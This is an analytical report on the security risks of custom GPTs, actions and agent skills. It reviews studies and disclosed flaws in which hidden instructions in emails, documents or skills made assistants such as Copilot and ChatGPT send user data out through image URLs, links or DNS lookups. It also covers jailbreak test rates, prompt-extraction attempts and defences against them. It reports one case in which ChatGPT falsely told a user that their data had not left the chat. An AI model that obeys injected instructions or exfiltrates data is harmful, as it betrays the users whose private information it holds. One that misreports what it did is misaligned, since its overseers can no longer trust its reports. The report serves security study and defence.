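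None of these studies used a model released in 2026, so their rates may be out of date. In the laboratory, the newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested still revealed roughly what their prompts were about. The file leaks through the first four routes depended mainly on OpenAI's website and permissions, so a better model wouldn't have prevented them. Repeating the studies would also mean switching to plugins, which deliver instructions and files differently.

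HR can check for leakage now by having a colleague with no editing rights open the assistant, send it one harmless question and search the recorded traffic for a distinctive sentence from the disciplinary guide. If the sentence is there, staff can already read the guide. If it isn't, the colleague still has to test whether the sandbox or the assistant's answers reveal the guide.

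## Studies of the risks to people who use assistants built by others

While HR has reason to worry that staff will read its files, staff also have reason to be careful with assistants built by strangers. For example, an employee in a dispute with her manager might not want to tell HR's assistant about it. She instead opens a public GPT for writing letters of complaint and types in what happened, with names and dates.

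OpenAI promises that a GPT's builder can't view a user's conversation, but an action can still send parts of it to an outside service that OpenAI doesn't audit and that may belong to the builder. Soon after GPTs launched, *Opening A Pandora's Box* (2024) examined the threats from those built by third parties, using a standard security checklist. Later studies tried to measure how common the risks are.

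### How an action sends a user's words outside

An action passes on part of a conversation in six steps:

1. The builder supplies a specification of the outside service. It lists each piece of data the service accepts, with a description in ordinary language.
2. When the user opens the GPT, the platform puts the builder's instructions and the specifications of all the GPT's actions into the context window.
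3. The user sends a message. The model works out whether the service could help and, if so, fills in the fields with text from the conversation.
4. ChatGPT may ask the user to approve the request.
5. The platform sends the request to the service, whose operator can store what arrives.
6. The service's reply enters the row of tokens, where it can affect the answer and any later requests.

The descriptions in step 1 largely determine how much information the model sends out of the chat, because it treats them as instructions. If the complaint GPT has a field for the type of letter, the server receives the word "complaint". If the field is described as a full account of the user's situation, the model will probably send the names and dates as well.

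Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, describe Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggested recipes. It had one action for a recipe service and another for an advertising service. The recipe service received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while the advertising service received the user's whole message, including health details. All of a GPT's actions share one context window, so whatever a user types for one service is available to the others. About 9% of the GPTs with actions had more than one.

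### What the actions collected

In May 2024, Wu and colleagues gathered almost 120,000 GPTs, mostly through unofficial directories. Only 4.6% had actions, but 83% of those actions connected to a service run by someone other than the GPT's builder. Each action's specification lists the data the service accepts, so the researchers could study the 4,592 actions without running them. GPT-4o sorted the data descriptions into 145 types, and human reviewers agreed with 92% of the roughly 2,000 choices they checked.

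Half of the actions collected at least five types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. The table shows some of the types.

| Type of data | Share of GPTs with actions that collect it |
|---|---|
| Search queries, raw or processed | 46.5% |
| Web addresses | 25.6% |
| Email address | 6.5% |
| API keys (passwords that programs use with each other) | 6.1% |
| Name | 3.8% |
| GPS coordinates | 2.3% |
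| Passwords | 0.7% |
| Medical records | 0.1% |

OpenAI prohibits actions from collecting passwords and other security credentials, yet 9.1% of the GPTs with actions did so. Since 4.6% of GPTs had actions, this is about 0.4% of all GPTs. Some of the fields for API keys may be meant for the builder's own key, which would not endanger the user. Other cases are harder to excuse. For example, a task planner called Cax TaskPal asked users to type their username and password into the chat, and said it needed them for OAuth. OAuth is a standard way of connecting accounts, designed so that users sign in with the service itself and nobody else receives their password.

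An advertising action called AdIntelli appeared in 3.5% of the GPTs with actions. It received each GPT's name and description, along with keywords about the conversation. A company whose action is in several GPTs could track a user across them if the requests contain something that identifies the user.

Nearly 2% of the GPTs with actions included the OpenAI Profile action, which could fetch users' phone numbers and email addresses. It had been a sample in OpenAI's editor, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many builders left it in by accident.

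### What the privacy policies disclosed

OpenAI required a privacy policy for each action but none for the GPT as a whole. The chat page didn't show which actions a GPT contained, so users who wanted to know where their messages might be sent would have had to find out which actions it used and then read a policy for each. Many policies would not have told them. Of those that appeared at least four times in the collection, 27% were empty and 5% were copies of OpenAI's own policy.

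Wu and colleagues used a language model to compare the data each action collected with its policy. Most types of data collected were missing from the policies. Only 5.8% of actions had a policy that covered everything they collected, even when vague wording counted as disclosure.

That figure is probably much too low. Two reviewers checked the program's verdicts on 625 items of data and found 87.4% of them correct. The program caught 98.8% of the items that the policies failed to disclose properly, but only 86.6% of the items it marked as undisclosed really were. If these are simple rates over the 625 items, the share $p$ that was truly undisclosed follows from

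$$p\left[0.0123 + 0.9877\left(\frac{1}{0.8657} - 1\right)\right] = 1 - 0.8744$$

which gives $p \approx 76\%$. The policies therefore disclosed about 24% of the items, and the program wrongly marked nearly half of those as undisclosed. If such mistakes are independent, an action that properly discloses five types of data has only about a 4% chance of passing on all five. The number of honest policies could thus be several times higher than 5.8%. The same check supports the broader finding, though, because about three quarters of the items still had no proper disclosure.

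### Seven threats and how many GPTs gave way

Builders can also endanger users through what an assistant writes. In the largest study of this kind, *Unsafe by design?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) drew a 5% random sample from a collection of 349,000 GPTs. In that sample, 14,904 GPTs were still accessible. A program sent each tested GPT one fixed message per threat and recorded whether the answer counted as vulnerable. An earlier version, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, contains the detailed counts.

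| Threat | What the message asked for | GPTs counted as vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Instructions for making an explosive, as part of a sentimental story | 96.5% |
| System prompt leakage | The builder's instructions | 92.9% |
| Phishing | An email that poses as a bank and tells the reader to log in through a link | 91.2% |
| Social engineering | A message based on someone's online profile that lures them to a fake company login page | 80.1% |
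| Malware | Code that records keystrokes, as part of a play | 69.5% |
| Reverse psychology | Names of piracy websites, supposedly in order to avoid them | 51.4% |
| "Do Everything Now" | A persona without restrictions | 6.0% |

The study's percentages come from tests of 4,648 GPTs, fewer than its headline suggests. The researchers tested all 4,248 GPTs in seven named categories, such as education and programming, but only 400 of the other 10,656, which were uncategorised or listed as "other". This second group therefore makes up 71% of the sample but only 9% of the tests. The imbalance matters most for social engineering, where 82% of the GPTs in the named categories complied but only 55% of the 400 did. Weighting the groups by their real size lowers the overall rate from 80% to about 63%.

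The scoring is a bigger problem because Ogundoyin and colleagues don't say whether a person or a program chose between 1 and 0, what the criteria were, or how often a second judge would have agreed. The role-play message, for example, could produce a usable recipe or a harmless bedtime story about a chemist, and the reader can't tell whether both counted.

The researchers conclude that over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection. Of the 4,248 GPTs in the seven named categories, only 20 (0.5%) resisted all seven messages. This is a demanding standard, because one of the messages is a request for websites to avoid, which many people would consider fair. But if a GPT's seven results were independent, the rates in the table imply that none would have resisted all seven, so something in those 20 GPTs evidently helped against very different requests. It may have been protective wording, or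 just a purpose so narrow that the GPT turned down anything off-topic.

Most of the seven tests concern a user who wants to harm somebody else. For example, a GPT that writes a fake bank email on request endangers the recipient rather than the user, so the rates are only indirectly relevant to the user's safety. The experiments on health disinformation are better evidence of what a malicious builder can do to someone who asks an honest question.

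The same messages had much less effect on eight OpenAI models without a builder's instructions. None of them wrote the phishing email or the social engineering message. The gap between 0 out of 8 and 91% of the GPTs is too large to be luck, but it doesn't prove that customising a model weakens it, because the GPTs may have run on different models. The leakage scores can't be compared, since a plain model has no builder's instructions to leak.

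### GPTs that break the platform's rules

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPTs follow OpenAI's published rules. They searched the GPT Store for words related to three rules, which forbid GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, assistance with academic cheating, and violations of other people's privacy. GPT-4o read each GPT's title and description and wrote five direct questions that invited it to break the rule. GPT-4o also judged the answers, using a more detailed version of each rule, and a GPT failed if any of its five answers broke the rule.

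Of 782 GPTs, 459 (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for those related to hacking and coding. The overall rate therefore depends mostly on how many GPTs of each kind the researchers collected, and is a poor estimate of the rate across the whole store.

Unlike Ogundoyin and colleagues, they compared the automated judgements with human ones. Three of the researchers first independently labelled whether each of the same 30 answers was a breach. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.83 for direct questions but only 0.13 for questions disguised as fiction or role-play. Because of this low agreement, they left disguised questions out of the main test. One person then labelled 40 answers to direct questions, and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 39 of them (97.5%).

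With so few answers, GPT-4o's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 87% to nearly 100%. Small errors also add up when one bad answer is enough to fail. If GPT-4o wrongly condemns an acceptable answer with probability $f$, a GPT that breaks no rules still fails with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^5$$

For $f = 1.5\%$ this is 7.3%, almost the same as the failure rate of the hacking and coding GPTs, so all of those failures could be false alarms. False alarms can't account for all of the 98% failure rate of romantic GPTs, but that figure may have another weakness. The search terms included "relationship", which probably also found GPTs that give advice to couples. Such a GPT failed if it went along with a single invitation to flirt, even though OpenAI wrote the rule for GPTs dedicated to romance.

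Breaches by romantic GPTs are also the most likely to hurt the user. Someone who gradually comes to depend on an artificial partner may not notice the harm, whereas a student who has an essay written for her may be punished but knows what she asked for. Any profit the builder of a romantic GPT makes comes from users' attention.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested plain GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They concluded that most of the breaches came from the models' own behaviour, and that customisation tended to amplify this rather than create new problems. This fits poorly with the phishing test, in which the plain models refused the requests. However, the two studies made different requests, and a model that refuses to imitate a bank may still write an essay. Removing a GPT from the store does little to prevent a breach that ordinary ChatGPT would also commit.

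### Why installing a skill is different from visiting a GPT

Skills and plugins bring a stranger's text into the user's own assistant. Suppose the employee installs a skill that improves the layout of letters. Her assistant first loads only a short description of it. When she asks for something that matches the description, the assistant loads the full instructions and runs any scripts in the package that the task needs. This saves space in the context window, but the assistant can also use the skill months after she installed it, in a session about something private.

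| | Visiting a custom GPT | Installing a skill or plugin |
|---|---|---|
| When the builder's text enters the session | When the user chooses the GPT | Whenever the assistant considers it relevant |
| What else the session may hold | What she types and attaches, or an existing chat if she brings the GPT into it | Her files, saved memory and connected accounts |
| What code can run | Programs in OpenAI's code sandbox | Scripts in the package, in some products on her own computer |
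| How long her consent lasts | ChatGPT may ask again before an action sends data | One approval may cover later file access, downloads and network connections |

If her assistant is connected to her mailbox, a letter to her lawyer and the layout skill's instructions could end up in the same sequence of tokens. The skill might contain a hidden instruction to copy the letter to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, but it is harder to defend against when it comes from a skill. Developers train models to ignore commands in web pages and search results, but they can't train them to ignore a skill, because a skill is meant to give instructions. The model would have to recognise that one particular instruction doesn't belong there.

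Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users approve and what a skill does. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill advertised as a GIF maker installed ransomware.

### A scan of 31,132 public skills

In December 2025, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two community marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. After they removed duplicates, very short or non-English skills, and those whose source had disappeared, 31,132 remained. Their scanner first used fixed rules and a set of ready-made classifiers to pick out 12,847 suspicious skills, and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet assessed each of these in full. In the end, the scanner flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of the 31,132.

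| Most serious finding | Skills | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | 1,619 | 5.2% | Hidden instructions, or code that collects passwords |
| Medium severity | 2,522 | 8.1% | Sending data to a fixed outside address |
| Low severity | 3,985 | 12.8% | Accepting any future version of an outside program library |

About half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems. For example, a skill that accepts any version of a library is exposed if someone later publishes a malicious version, but its author has probably just followed a common bad habit.

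To check the scanner, two security researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing its results. They found 63 with a vulnerability. The scanner caught 52 of these and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 sound skills, a false-positive rate of 5.8%. If $p$ is the true share of vulnerable skills in the whole collection, the scanner should flag

$$0.825\,p + 0.058\,(1 - p) = 0.261$$

which gives $p \approx 26.5\%$. The false alarms and the missed cases nearly cancel out, so the overall share is about right even though roughly one flagged skill in six is a mistake. Four of the eight false alarms were security tools, which have to look for passwords and weak points in order to do their job.

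The scan's results are less convincing for prompt injection, which it found in only 209 skills, or 0.7%. Human reviewers found it in 37 of the 200 skills they checked, and the scanner detected 78% of those cases. At that rate, it should have flagged more than 4,000 skills in the full collection. The 200 were not a simple random sample, because the researchers took half from each marketplace and balanced them by features such as scripts, but this seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. The 0.7% figure is therefore not evidence that hidden instructions are rare.

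Liu and colleagues say the high-severity findings strongly suggest malicious intent, but when they read the 87 most dangerous-looking skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in only 23 (26%). The others did risky things that an honest but careless author might also do, such as sending a backup to a badly configured server. The 23 make up less than 0.1% of the collection. The true number of malicious skills must be higher because the researchers read so few by hand, but the study doesn't establish that it is anywhere near 1,619.

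Among skills with scripts, 40.6% were flagged, compared with 24.2% of those that contained only instructions and reference files. Skills with scripts were therefore about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. The paper's figure of "2.12 times more likely" is a ratio of odds. Avoiding scripts would protect users from only about a fifth of the flagged skills, because nearly nine in ten of all skills had no scripts. Whether a skill had been updated in the past 90 days made no clear difference.

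### Who checks before publication

Rodriguez and colleagues report that OpenAI used automated and human checks to review GPTs before they could appear in its store. The researchers still found romantic companions, which are explicitly prohibited, by searching the store for "girlfriend". Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms also said it might not review GPTs. A review couldn't establish how data sent through an action would be handled, because the service's operator can change what the server does with it at any time.

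The two skill marketplaces gathered skills automatically from public code repositories and had no mandatory security review, so a skill could be listed without anyone having read it. Anthropic's documentation advises people to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit others thoroughly. Few people who use these products because they can't program could audit a skill that contains scripts. The marketplaces' popularity figures don't replace a review either. In a sample that over-represented risky skills, the scanner flagged 35% of those from repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and 46% of the rest.

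These results come from open marketplaces two months after Claude Code introduced skills, and Liu and colleagues expect the rates to change. A company that lets its staff install only skills from its own administrators faces a different risk, which depends mostly on how carefully those administrators read them.

### Risky features and actual harm

A scan of a store can count fields that ask for passwords, or scripts that send files away, but it can't count victims. For a skill $i$ with $n_i$ users, let $t_i$ be the chance that a user's assistant ever loads it and $h_i$ the chance that she comes to harm if it does. The expected number of people harmed is

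$$\sum_i n_i \, t_i \, h_i$$

The scans roughly indicate which skills could have an $h_i$ above zero, but they seldom measure its size, and marketplaces publish only crude figures for $n_i$. One popular malicious skill can do more damage than many that nobody installs. A backup skill in Liu and colleagues' collection, which gathered passwords and keys and sent them to an outside server, had 2,847 downloads. Nobody has reported how many people ran it or whether anyone used what it collected.

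Running the code gives stronger evidence than scanning it. Liu and colleagues ran 25 skills that the scanner had classified with high confidence, and 72% behaved in an exploitable way, though this shows only what the skills did in a test.

A scan can also miss harm from skills that have been deleted. In this collection, 7,353 skills had no source left to analyse because their repositories were deleted before the analysis. Many authors were probably just tidying up, but marketplaces and users also remove malicious skills once they notice them, and these statistics would not include the people who had already installed one.

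## Disclosed flaws, incidents and a lawsuit

Security researchers can carry out an attack on their own accounts to show that data actually gets from a user's chat to an attacker, which a scan of a store can't show. They normally report the flaw to the company and publish the details after it has released a fix. Some of the best-documented cases involve custom GPTs, and others involve assistants that can read a user's email or documents, as HR's assistant could if someone connected it to a mailbox.

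### How builders could read users' chats

Researchers have found ways to bypass both the rule that prevents builders from accessing users' chats and the approval requests that ChatGPT may show for actions.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger built an early malicious GPT in December 2023, a month after custom GPTs launched. Called The Thief, it used a game of tic-tac-toe as a pretext to try to get the player's email address and password and send them to an outside server, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*. It could also forward ordinary chat messages. This was possible because ChatGPT loaded images from any website, as Rehberger explains in *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* on his blog, Embrace The Red. To load an image, the user's browser sends the image's web address to the site that hosts it, and extra text can be added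 to the end of that address. If the model writes an address that contains the user's password, the browser sends the password to the site when it requests the image.

OpenAI started rolling out a fix after the post appeared. At first it seemed to cover only the website, so the attack kept working in the mobile apps, and it didn't stop every attempt on the website. Rehberger still called the fix a "step in the right direction", according to SecurityWeek.

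Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports a way to get data out of ChatGPT's code sandbox, which OpenAI says cannot contact the internet directly. Programs in the sandbox couldn't open a website, but they could look up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into numerical addresses. Whoever runs a domain can see the lookups for names under it. A program could therefore put part of a conversation into a made-up name under the attacker's domain and send it to the attacker by looking up that name.

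A full domain name has at most 253 characters, so one lookup carries only about 130 characters of ordinary text after encoding. That is still enough for an attacker seeking specific information. A patient's name and a 100-word diagnosis come to perhaps 600 characters, or about five lookups.

To demonstrate the flaw, the researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results with the patient's name on it, described some symptoms and received an assessment. The researchers' server also received the name and the assessment. ChatGPT didn't ask for approval, because the model treated the sandbox as unable to send data out. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said no and explained that the file was in a secure internal location, so users can't rely on a GPT's own answer to find out whether it has leaked their data.

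The attack also worked in an ordinary chat if the user pasted in a prompt from a website, and Check Point Research suggests that attackers could advertise such a prompt as a way to unlock paid features. With a custom GPT, the user only had to open it and start typing. An attacker could also use the channel in the other direction to send commands into the sandbox, and neither the commands nor the results passed through the model's safety checks.

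OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before the researchers published. They report no use of the channel outside their own tests.

### Emails and documents that give the assistant orders

An outsider can steal data without building an assistant if an existing assistant reads text the outsider wrote, has access to private data, and there is a way for that data to get out. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an employee's email and company documents, has met these conditions more than once.

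*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Copilot from February 2024. A phishing email instructed Copilot to find sensitive information in the inbox and put it into a link using characters that are invisible on screen. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

The company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that attackers could exploit without the user clicking anything. The attacker sent an email, and when Copilot retrieved it, the model followed the instructions inside. It fetched data from beyond the email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind, in the sense that the attack worked on a product in use. Microsoft fixed the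 flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, Microsoft gave it 9.3 and the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Under the standard formula, a flaw scores 7.5 if anyone can use it over the network without the victim's help and it fully exposes data but changes nothing. The score rises to 9.3 if the damage spreads beyond the faulty component and the attacker can also alter a little data. The two bodies probably disagreed about how far the damage could reach. Neither score measures how likely an attack is or shows whether attackers were using the flaw.

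ShadowLeak was a similar flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources to write a report. If a user had connected it to Gmail, hidden text in an email could make it collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, so an employer monitoring staff laptops might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

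The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* describes the case most like the altered insurer's booklet, a Google Doc with instructions in white type at font size 1. The attacker shared the document with the victim, who had linked ChatGPT to her Google Drive. When she asked for a summary of a meeting, ChatGPT could find the document, search the Drive for API keys and send them to an outside server as part of a web address. OpenAI quickly patched this particular attack, which could extract only small amounts of data, not entire documents. Small amounts can still do harm, because an API key is usually shorter than a paragraph and can give access to a whole account, and a model can pick out the most valuable sentence in a long file before sending it.

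Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, presented this and other attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. The attacks affected products from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* (2025). The researchers call them "zero-click", meaning that the user doesn't have to make a mistake, such as opening a suspicious link, though in the Google Doc case the user still had to ask ChatGPT something.

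### An ordinary web flaw in actions

Some flaws in custom GPTs have little to do with language models. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that in 2025 Jacob Krut, an engineer at Open Security, noticed a weakness in actions while building a GPT. OpenAI's servers send an action's requests, and Krut got them to contact an address inside their own cloud network that outsiders can't reach. Engineers call this server-side request forgery.

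The reply contained an access token for Microsoft's Azure cloud, a temporary pass that programs use to identify themselves. The harm such a token can do depends on what it gives access to, and Krut's result doesn't show that he could have read anyone's chats or files. Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, reports that OpenAI patched the flaw, which was rated high severity. Here the attacker is the builder and the most direct victim is the platform, but a serious breach of the platform could expose every builder and user on it.

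### How much the disclosures prove

The table puts the same questions to each case. "Demonstration" means that the documented attack was the researchers' own.

| Case | Text or setting that started it | Way out for the data | Fix | Use against real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Thief, 2023 | Builder's instructions | Web address of an image | Partial at first | Demonstration |
| Copilot link, 2024 | Email | Link that the user had to click | July 2024 | Demonstration |
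| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Automatic request | Fixed by Microsoft | None known to Microsoft |
| Google Doc, 2025 | Shared document | Web address | Patched by OpenAI | Demonstration |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Email | Request from OpenAI's servers | August 2025 | No evidence of a campaign |
| Azure token, 2025 | Settings of an action | Reply to OpenAI's server | Patched by November 2025 | Demonstration |
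| Personal doctor, 2026 | Builder's instructions | DNS lookups | February 2026 | Demonstration |

These routes are well established, since companies took the time to fix the flaws. Less is known about how reliably each attack worked, because a researcher needs only one success to make a video. The laboratory experiments on planted text also counted failures.

The reports also don't reveal how often criminals used the same routes before the fix. When a company says that it knows of no exploitation, the value of that statement depends on how much the company could see. Suppose that an attack has a probability $d$ of being noticed and that attackers carried out $n$ of them. The chance that nobody noticed any is

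$$(1 - d)^n$$

if the attacks are independent. With $d = 5\%$ and $n = 20$, this is 36%, so silence would be weak evidence that no attacks took place. With $d = 50\%$, it would be about one in a million. The platform's logs might put $d$ near the higher figure, but outsiders can't check, and in a case like ShadowLeak the victim's employer had little to go on.

Aim Security, Zenity and Check Point all sell security products, which gives them a reason to choose alarming examples. A GPT that leaks a diagnosis attracts more attention than one that leaks a recipe, even if the flaw is the same. This is a reason to be sceptical of their claims about how common or imminent an attack is, especially when they describe what criminals might do. It is a weaker reason to doubt their technical findings, which OpenAI or Microsoft could test for themselves. OpenAI and Microsoft, in turn, have an incentive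 to play down the consequences.

Researchers also tend to study popular products, so the long list of cases for ChatGPT and Copilot doesn't show that smaller products are safer. They usually wait for a fix before they publish, so none of the specific routes in the table should still work as described. But closing one route may leave others open. Attackers first extracted data through images, and later through links and DNS lookups. Amazon closed the link route in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links, a fix that works even if the model follows an attacker's instructions.

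### Grok's changed instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated topics. No outside attacker was involved. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when someone asked Grok to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it wrote about violence against white farmers. The news channel CNBC got similar replies in its own test, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, so users' screenshots are not the only evidence.

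The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. After more than a day, xAI published an explanation, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. The company said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. An employee had got round the company's code review, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. xAI didn't name the employee or say how the change was made. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

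The timing fits xAI's explanation. Retraining a large model usually takes much longer than a few hours, while a new line in a system prompt affects the next answer. But a change in other software that feeds text to the model could take effect just as quickly, and outsiders had only xAI's account of what had happened. The explanation also doesn't make clear why an instruction about one political topic changed answers about baseball. The new text may have told Grok to raise the topic whatever the user asked, or Grok may have applied a narrower instruction too broadly.

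Grok's own answers don't resolve this because they contradict each other. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the theory, but it told someone else that its system prompt required it to accept the theory as real.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without a review. Publication lets outsiders inspect the wording, but they still have to trust that the published text is the one in use. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI had not said whether this had the same cause. Its headline refers to a later reversal, in July, when xAI undid other changes to the prompt. If the racist answers stopped as a result, that would be further evidence that the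 prompt contributed to them, though a company in that position may also add filters or delete posts at the same time.

The incidents support the experimental finding that text in the system prompt can change a model's answers on a large scale without training. They are less useful for working out how many lines it takes, because xAI didn't release a before-and-after comparison of the text from May. Requiring a second person to approve each edit would also help at HR's much smaller scale.

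### Whether a system prompt can be a trade secret

OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company, offers doctors an assistant that answers clinical questions from medical research. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, over attempts to extract the assistant's system prompt. The lawsuit matters to any builder who sells an assistant because it raised the question of whether using prompts to make a chatbot reveal its instructions is theft.

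OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Pathway's chief medical officer, who is based in Montreal, registered with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida and then tried dozens of times to obtain the prompt. He allegedly asked for it openly in some messages, and in others attached the request to a question about a drug or asked for the answer in French. Researchers use the same methods in extraction experiments. The complaint accepts that companies may test a competitor's product, which it compares to a soda maker tasting a rival's drink, but it compares prompt injection to entering the rival's premises under a false identity to get the recipe.

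Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. To win, the owner must show that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it unlawfully.

In June 2025, Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on the ground that Pathway had taken nothing. The complaint describes attempts and concedes that what Pathway obtained "remains unclear". Pathway says the chatbot replied, in varying words, that the question was outside its scope, and argues that trade secret law doesn't cover a failed attempt. It also argues that OpenEvidence never identified the secret. The complaint calls the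 prompt a blueprint, a brain and a crown jewel, but doesn't reveal its contents, even to the judge under seal. Some companies publish their system prompts, so Pathway wanted OpenEvidence to explain what made this one worth protecting.

The two sides also describe the conduct differently, with OpenEvidence alleging repeated attacks over many months and Pathway describing a single 15-minute chat in November 2024. A chat of that length could include dozens of messages, but the accounts still conflict on duration. Pathway says that its officer used his real name, that Canadian doctors don't have the American identification number, and that an OpenEvidence engineer had registered with Pathway under similar pretences. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and no trial has tested their claims. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the complaint's properly stated facts are true,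 so even a ruling for OpenEvidence at that stage would not have established what happened.

OpenEvidence also sued for computer fraud, breach of its terms of use, unfair competition and getting round a technical lock on copyrighted material. Pathway Medical cites a 2024 report by the US Copyright Office against the copyright claim. According to Pathway, the office concluded that adversarial prompts don't get round such a lock because the technology can't distinguish them from ordinary prompts. This difficulty resembles the one that makes prompt injection possible, and it leaves the legal line between permitted use and a break-in unclear.

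Pathway's defence relied on having obtained nothing. The case would be harder if the chatbot had revealed the prompt. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details that a model gives out freely can still be a trade secret. A defendant could argue that such text is easy to find out, citing the measurements in which most published GPTs revealed at least part of their instructions on request. The builder could reply that tricking a model isn't a proper means of getting the text, and that she had told the model to keep it secret. It is uncertain whether a court would count that instruction as a reasonable measure, because models often fail to follow it. Restricted accounts, contracts and records of suspicious requests would probably make a stronger case. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that lawyers and professors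 found the trade-secret claim the most interesting part of the suit.

The courts have had little chance to answer these questions. In June 2025, OpenEvidence brought similar suits against Veracity-Health and Doximity, a network for doctors. Doximity then bought Pathway for $26 million in cash and up to $37 million in shares, closing the deal on 29 July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity acquires Pathway Medical for $63M to bolster AI tools for doctors*. OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint against Pathway in August but dropped that case in October. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in its suit against Doximity and kept the right to sue Pathway again. OpenEvidence also settled with Veracity that autumn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack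 Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

On 15 October 2026, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle the remaining lawsuit and a counterclaim (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). If they complete the settlement, the dispute will end without a verdict on whether extracting a system prompt is theft of a trade secret.

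## Tests of defences

Builders and platforms can try to prevent the theft of prompts by rewording the system prompt, checking the model's inputs and outputs, training the model not to reveal its instructions, or using ordinary software to limit what the model can read and do.

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed list of messages written before the defence existed. Real attackers read the refusal and change their approach, so a low leakage rate is much stronger evidence that the defence works if the attackers in the test could adapt.

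### Protective wording in the prompt

The cheapest defence is a line that forbids the assistant to reveal its instructions. In the test of 10,000 published GPTs, about a fifth had such wording, and plain requests worked on 77.5% of those. Plain requests worked on 95.15% of the whole sample, so the rate $x$ for the GPTs without protective wording follows from

$$0.2 \times 0.775 + 0.8\,x = 0.9515$$

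which gives $x \approx 99.6\%$. The wording therefore stopped plain requests on roughly one protected GPT in five. It did much less against researchers who adapted. When they disguised their requests, and revised some of them by hand, 378 of the 485 GPTs that had held out gave way. (All these rates are upper limits, because the test counted OpenAI's standard opening sentence as a leak.)

Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, let a program search for better wording. The builder's prompt $P$ stays as it is, and the program adds a short protective text $S$, which they call a shield, at the end. GPT-4o mini proposes five shields. The program tests each one with 50 attack messages and a set of ordinary questions, then shows GPT-4o mini the best shields so far with their scores and asks for five more. After up to ten rounds, it keeps the shield with the lowest value of

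$$L(P, S) + 100 \times \max(0,\; 0.9 - U(P, S))$$

$L$ measures how much of the prompt's wording the attacks recover, with most weight on the most successful attack. $U$ measures the quality of the assistant's answers to ordinary questions, relative to its answers before the shield was added. The second term heavily penalises any shield that pushes $U$ below 90%.

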